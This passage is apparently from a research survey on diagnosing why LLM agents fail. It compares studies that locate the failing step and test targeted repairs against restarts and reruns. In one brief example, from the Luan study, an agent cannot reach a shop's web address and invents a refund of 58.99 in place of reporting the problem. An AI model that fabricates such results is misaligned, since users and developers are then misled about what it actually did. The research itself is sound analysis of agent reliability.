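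The loop also affects the Shapley values, because they depend on which stage the queries are counted under. In the invented example, correcting reasoning alone raised accuracy from 40% to 45%. If this corrected only the final deduction, the agent kept its bad queries. Suppose fixing those queries accounted for half of the 20 points gained by correcting retrieval alone. Counting query writing as reasoning could then raise the reasoning-only score to about 55%, without any change to the agent or its search engine. Researchers who report such values should state exactly what they corrected.

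### Direct and total effects

After supplying a missing document, an experimenter can ask for the answer at once or let the agent keep working. The document's direct effect is how much it changes the answer when the agent's other actions stay the same. The total effect also includes the results of what the agent does differently afterward, such as looking up a second rule that the document mentions. If accuracy rises from 10% to 50% when the agent answers at once, and to 80% when it keeps working, the extra 30 points come from its later actions.

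Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing only an agent's history also measures a direct effect. If the shop's agent has already emailed the customer a return label, changing "30 days" to "21 days" in its notes shows whether it would now refuse the return. But the customer still has the label, which is part of the original error's total effect.

Resampling a step measures its total effect, because the later steps change too. Isolating its direct effect would require both versions of the run to make the same random choices, which Shah considers hard once their texts have diverged.

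The total effect is usually better for judging whether a change will help customers, while the direct effect is more useful for checking whether the agent understood a particular document.

### Is there always one root cause?

Failures of multi-agent systems often have several reasonable explanations, according to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three experts separately read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had led to failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, while 56.1% had a single vote. Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of a good strategy. One may fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, and another may not. The study proposes ranking steps by votes and repairing the top ones first.

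Disagreement between experts doesn't prove that a failure has several causes. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert would mark more than a lenient one. Their votes also don't show which corrections would have made the run succeed.

Annotators agreed more when they had to choose a single component and step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures, mostly from the same two multi-agent systems and the same sets of tasks. Before any discussion, agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators also had fuller records and a rule for hard cases that the failing step is the one at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, annotators following this rule blame the fact-checking agent.

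The step that gets blamed depends on the rule used to choose it. *PIVOT* (2026) describes travel plans that break a requirement when the agent assembles them, although choices several steps earlier had made this unavoidable. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the decisive step and defends it as the most practical place for a repair. *DeFA* (2026) accepts that several steps may qualify and chooses the one that most directly explains the failure.

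These positions conflict less if the step chosen for repair doesn't have to be the only cause of the failure. When several corrections would each make the run succeed, a developer can choose the one that takes the least work or prevents the most other failures. Sometimes no single correction is enough, and it would then be better to give the developer a set of errors to correct together. In one collection of failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 11%, although by a narrow definition.

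## Does knowing the failing stage help to repair the agent?

One way to test a diagnosis is to see whether a repair based on it works better than other repairs. In several experiments, repairs aimed at a suspected error fixed more failed runs than restarting the agent did. But in some of these experiments, the system making the repairs was also given more attempts or the correct answer. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether diagnosing old failures helps an agent with new tasks.

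### What should a targeted repair beat?

Suppose a developer thinks the shop's agent miscounted the days and tells it to recount them. If the agent now gives the right answer, it might have done so anyway on a second try. To find out what the diagnosis contributed, the developer can compare this repair with others:

| Alternative to "recount the days" | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Replay the step with no advice | Does the repair do more than a second attempt? |
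| Say "check your work" at the same step | Does naming the error help more than general advice? |
| Say "search for the policy again" at the same step | Did the diagnosis pick the right stage? |
| Say "recount the days" at another step | Did the diagnosis pick the right step? |

Each repair should have the same number of attempts and use about the same amount of computation. No repair should use the correct answer, because a developer who already has it doesn't need the agent. No study described below makes all four comparisons under these conditions.

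### Repairing the run at a suspicious step

SymTrace, the replay system that Luan and colleagues built, comes fairly close. It uses simple rules to check each step for warning signs, such as an agent that repeats itself, carries on after an error or claims something its actions don't support. A language model then confirms or rejects each warning. SymTrace restores the run at the first step with strong enough evidence, tells the agent what looks wrong and lets it continue.

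Luan and colleagues compared this with five other repairs on their 536 failures:

| Repair | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Specific advice at the suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% |
| General advice at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| General advice at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Restart with no advice | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Restart after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Restart with general criticism of the failed answer | Up to 3 | 3.7% |

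The targeted repair had no more attempts than the others, and no method saw the correct answer, so neither factor can explain its lead. But it differed from the random repair in both the step chosen and the advice given, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. Giving general advice at the suspicious step would separate the two effects.

The restarts may also have been unusually weak. Their prompt asked for only an answer and a short note about what evidence would be needed. The agents made 1,021 recorded API calls in more than 1,500 restarts, compared with 1,328 in 536 targeted repairs. Many restarted agents may therefore have guessed instead of looking anything up, and the targeted advice may have worked partly by getting agents to look things up.

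The experiment included only failed runs, and SymTrace found a step to repair in all of them. A developer who wanted to use it on live runs would also need to know how often it interrupts a run that is going well.

Canale and Soulis tested more directly whether it matters which step is repaired. They had a strong model repair failures at whichever step it chose, then made it repair them at the last step instead. This lowered its score by 17.1 percentage points, which shows that a repair can come too late. Both scores subtract the success rate of a placebo replay, so the difference doesn't come from having a second attempt.

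### Matching the repair to the stage

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, tested whether it helps to choose a repair according to the type of error. Their system uses a trained model to read a failed run, find the earliest error and assign it to one of four types. (The coverage rule in *When Failures Propagate* is a much simpler method that borrows from this system.) Each type has its own repair:

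| Type of error | Matching repair | Success if diagnosed correctly | Success if misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: the answer is right but in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer | 41.3% | 11.1% |
| Reasoning: the agent had enough evidence but used it wrongly | Reason again from the point of the error | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| Retriever: a good query missed the evidence | Reword the query and fetch more results | 17.7% | 12.2% |
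| Search: faulty reasoning led to a bad query | Make a new plan and search again | 16.5% | 7.2% |

A diagnosis counts as correct here if it matches the one from a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus. Across all four types, repairs succeeded 22.1% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 10.5% after a wrong one.

This doesn't prove that the diagnosis helped, because failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair. A stronger test tries different repairs on the same failures. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets, Jiao and colleagues repaired 11.4% of failures with the full method. The rate fell to 6.3% when they used one general repair for every type of error, and to 8.6% when they repaired each run from its beginning instead of from the suspected error. Knowing the type of error and its location therefore both seem to have helped.

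The full method also repaired more failures than a complete rerun for all six combinations of agent and model (12.4% to 22.5%, compared with 6.9% to 16.6%). The reruns took 1.7 to 4 times as long, so the method's advantage didn't come from spending more time on each failure. However, training the diagnosing model took extra work beforehand.

Some of the advantage may still have come from something other than the diagnosis. The repair for retriever errors fetches more documents than the original search, which might help even if the diagnosis is wrong. A fairer comparison would have the rerun fetch more documents too. Format repairs also count as successes, even though the agent already had the right answer. For example, if the expected answer is "27" and the agent writes "27 days", deleting "days" counts as a successful repair.

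It is less clear from the comparison how much the method depends on having the correct answer. Jiao and colleagues used the correct answers to select the failed runs, so every method was applied only to answers already known to be wrong. Knowing the correct answer also makes a format error much easier to recognize. The method might therefore do worse on a customer's question that nobody has answered yet.

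### When the repairer knows the answer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested repairs in *DoVer* because they distrusted the labels that mark where a run failed. They reviewed 29 failures from Who&When and considered the marked step uncertain in 14, often because the agents had tried several strategies and made a different mistake in each. DoVer therefore divides a run into separate attempts at the task and suggests an error in each. To test a repair, it rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point and runs the agents from there three times.

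On two groups of tasks from Who&When, 17.6% of the continuations succeeded, compared with 27.5% on a set of easier questions and 49.0% on school mathematics. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that criticize the finished run and then revise the answer or let the agents work for one more round. Neither method corrected any of the 26 failures in one of the Who&When groups.

These results don't show how much the diagnosis itself helped. In that group, DoVer made about four repairs per failure and ran each three times, so it had about 12 chances to fix each one. The model that wrote the repairs also saw the correct answer, and Ma and colleagues didn't replay the runs without a repair. The lack of such replays matters most on mathematics, where 42.1% of one system's failed runs in the MASIF study succeeded when replayed unchanged. Much of DoVer's 49.0% could therefore be due to chance recovery.

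DoVer's check on whether the agents carried out each repair is more informative. Of 99 repairs in the group with 26 failures, 16 led to success in at least two of three continuations. In another 21, the agents followed the new instruction but got little or no closer to the answer, so Ma and colleagues rejected those diagnoses. For example, DoVer suggested that an agent had failed to find a file of train passenger numbers, but the agent had already opened it. The agent opened the file again as instructed and still failed. This evidence is limited, because a repair based on a correct diagnosis can also fail if the run contains a second error.

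*CausalFlow* searches more widely. It tries up to three small corrections at every step except the last, and counts a failure as repaired if any of them works. By this measure it repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. But a run of ten steps gets up to 27 chances. If each correction had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, 75% of such runs would appear repaired:

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

The model that writes the corrections is shown the correct answer and told not to use it directly. *CausalFlow* tested how much seeing the answer helps by hiding it. On SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web search questions, the share of corrections that worked fell from 62.6% to 41.4%. On medical questions it fell from 64.7% to 58.7%, and on mathematics and programming it did not fall. The answer may matter less in programming because a model can check its code by running the tests.

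Locating the error was no advantage on short programming tasks. Self-Refine, which criticizes and rewrites a whole solution without looking for a decisive step, repaired 80.3% of its failures, compared with 41.2% for *CausalFlow*. The *CausalFlow* figure is uncertain because the paper lists 523 successes and 488 failures, which add up to more than its 947 tasks. *CausalFlow* made smaller edits, which may help a developer see what went wrong, but a user who only wants working code would prefer Self-Refine.

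The mathematics results also look less impressive when compared with an ordinary run. *CausalFlow* requires the agent to record its work as a series of labeled steps, and in this format the agent solved 75.0% of the problems. Repairs raised this to 88.1%, the same score the model got when it worked in its usual way without repairs.

### From one run to new tasks

Huo and colleagues distinguish correcting a run in progress from making sure the agent doesn't repeat the mistake. For example, telling the shop's agent to recount the days helps one customer, but giving it a date calculator could help every later customer too.

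*AgentDebug* mainly does the first. It looks for the root cause of a failure and sends the agent corrective feedback, which raised success on household tasks, general research questions and online shopping by a relative 26%. That would take an agent from 50% to 63%, for example. But an agent that receives feedback on a failed task also gets to try it again, so the 26% measures the value of the diagnosis only if the agents in the comparison had the same number of attempts.

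Training on located errors can help a model diagnose failures. *AgentDebug* includes a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on debugging examples, that detects errors better than GPT-4.1. AgenTracer's small model is another example. Neither result shows that an agent trained on located errors makes fewer errors. *CausalFlow* proposes training agents on pairs of wrong and corrected steps, but doesn't test this.

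Diagnosing a failure and preventing one also seem to be different skills. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs live, with one chance to replace an action before the agent did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterward but the worst of the five at live supervision. It scored 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor than when repairing the same runs afterward.

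Even a correct explanation of a failure may not be enough to improve the agent's next attempt. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) makes this point about software agents and tries to turn each diagnosis into specific guidance. *ProbeAgent* (2026) looks for the same error in different tasks. For example, an agent that analyzes data but doesn't export a spreadsheet may be making the same mistake as one that queries a database but doesn't save the results. Both finish the computation without delivering its output, so one change to the agent's instructions might fix both.

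Ma and colleagues found two such general problems when they examined repairs the agents couldn't carry out. The web-browsing agent had no command for jumping to the bottom of a page, and it couldn't read PDF files. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer solved three failures it had been stuck on. These fixes could help with any task that involves a long page or a PDF, but the three successes came from the same failures that suggested them. To measure how well such fixes carry over, researchers could diagnose failures on half of a set of tasks, change the agent, and test it on the other half. For comparison, a second team could spend the same effort improving the agent without seeing the diagnoses.

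### Would a better model make diagnosis unnecessary?

A skeptic could argue that developers should wait for better models. Suppose an agent succeeds only if retrieval, comprehension and reasoning all go right, and each independently does so 80% of the time. The agent will then succeed on about 51% of tasks. Perfecting one stage raises this to 64%, but a new model that gets each stage right 90% of the time raises it to 73%. Nobody has to work out which stage was failing, and the improvement applies to new tasks from the start. A repair designed around an old model's weakness may be useless a few months later.

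Some of the evidence supports this view. In Canale and Soulis's data, the strongest agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced none of the 62 failures but 18 of the 25 successful runs used for comparison. In the bug repair test described earlier, GPT-6.1-Sol fixed 80 of 105 bugs without being told where they were, while Qwen3-14B fixed 3. No single-stage repair described in this section produced a gain that large.

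A better model still can't read a document that its tools can't open, or apply an amendment that is missing from the shop's search index. One of the failures that Luan and colleagues collected began when the agent tried to visit "\_\_SHOPPING\_\_", a placeholder that someone should have replaced with the shop's web address. A better model might have reported the problem instead of inventing a refund of 58.99, but it still couldn't have looked up the order.

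Strong models can also benefit from a repair to one stage. GPT-5 was the most accurate model in the original BrowseComp-Plus comparison, and a better search engine still raised its score by 14 points. Developers can combine repairs with model upgrades by saving the tasks their agent fails and running them several times with each new model. The tasks that still fail are most worth diagnosing.
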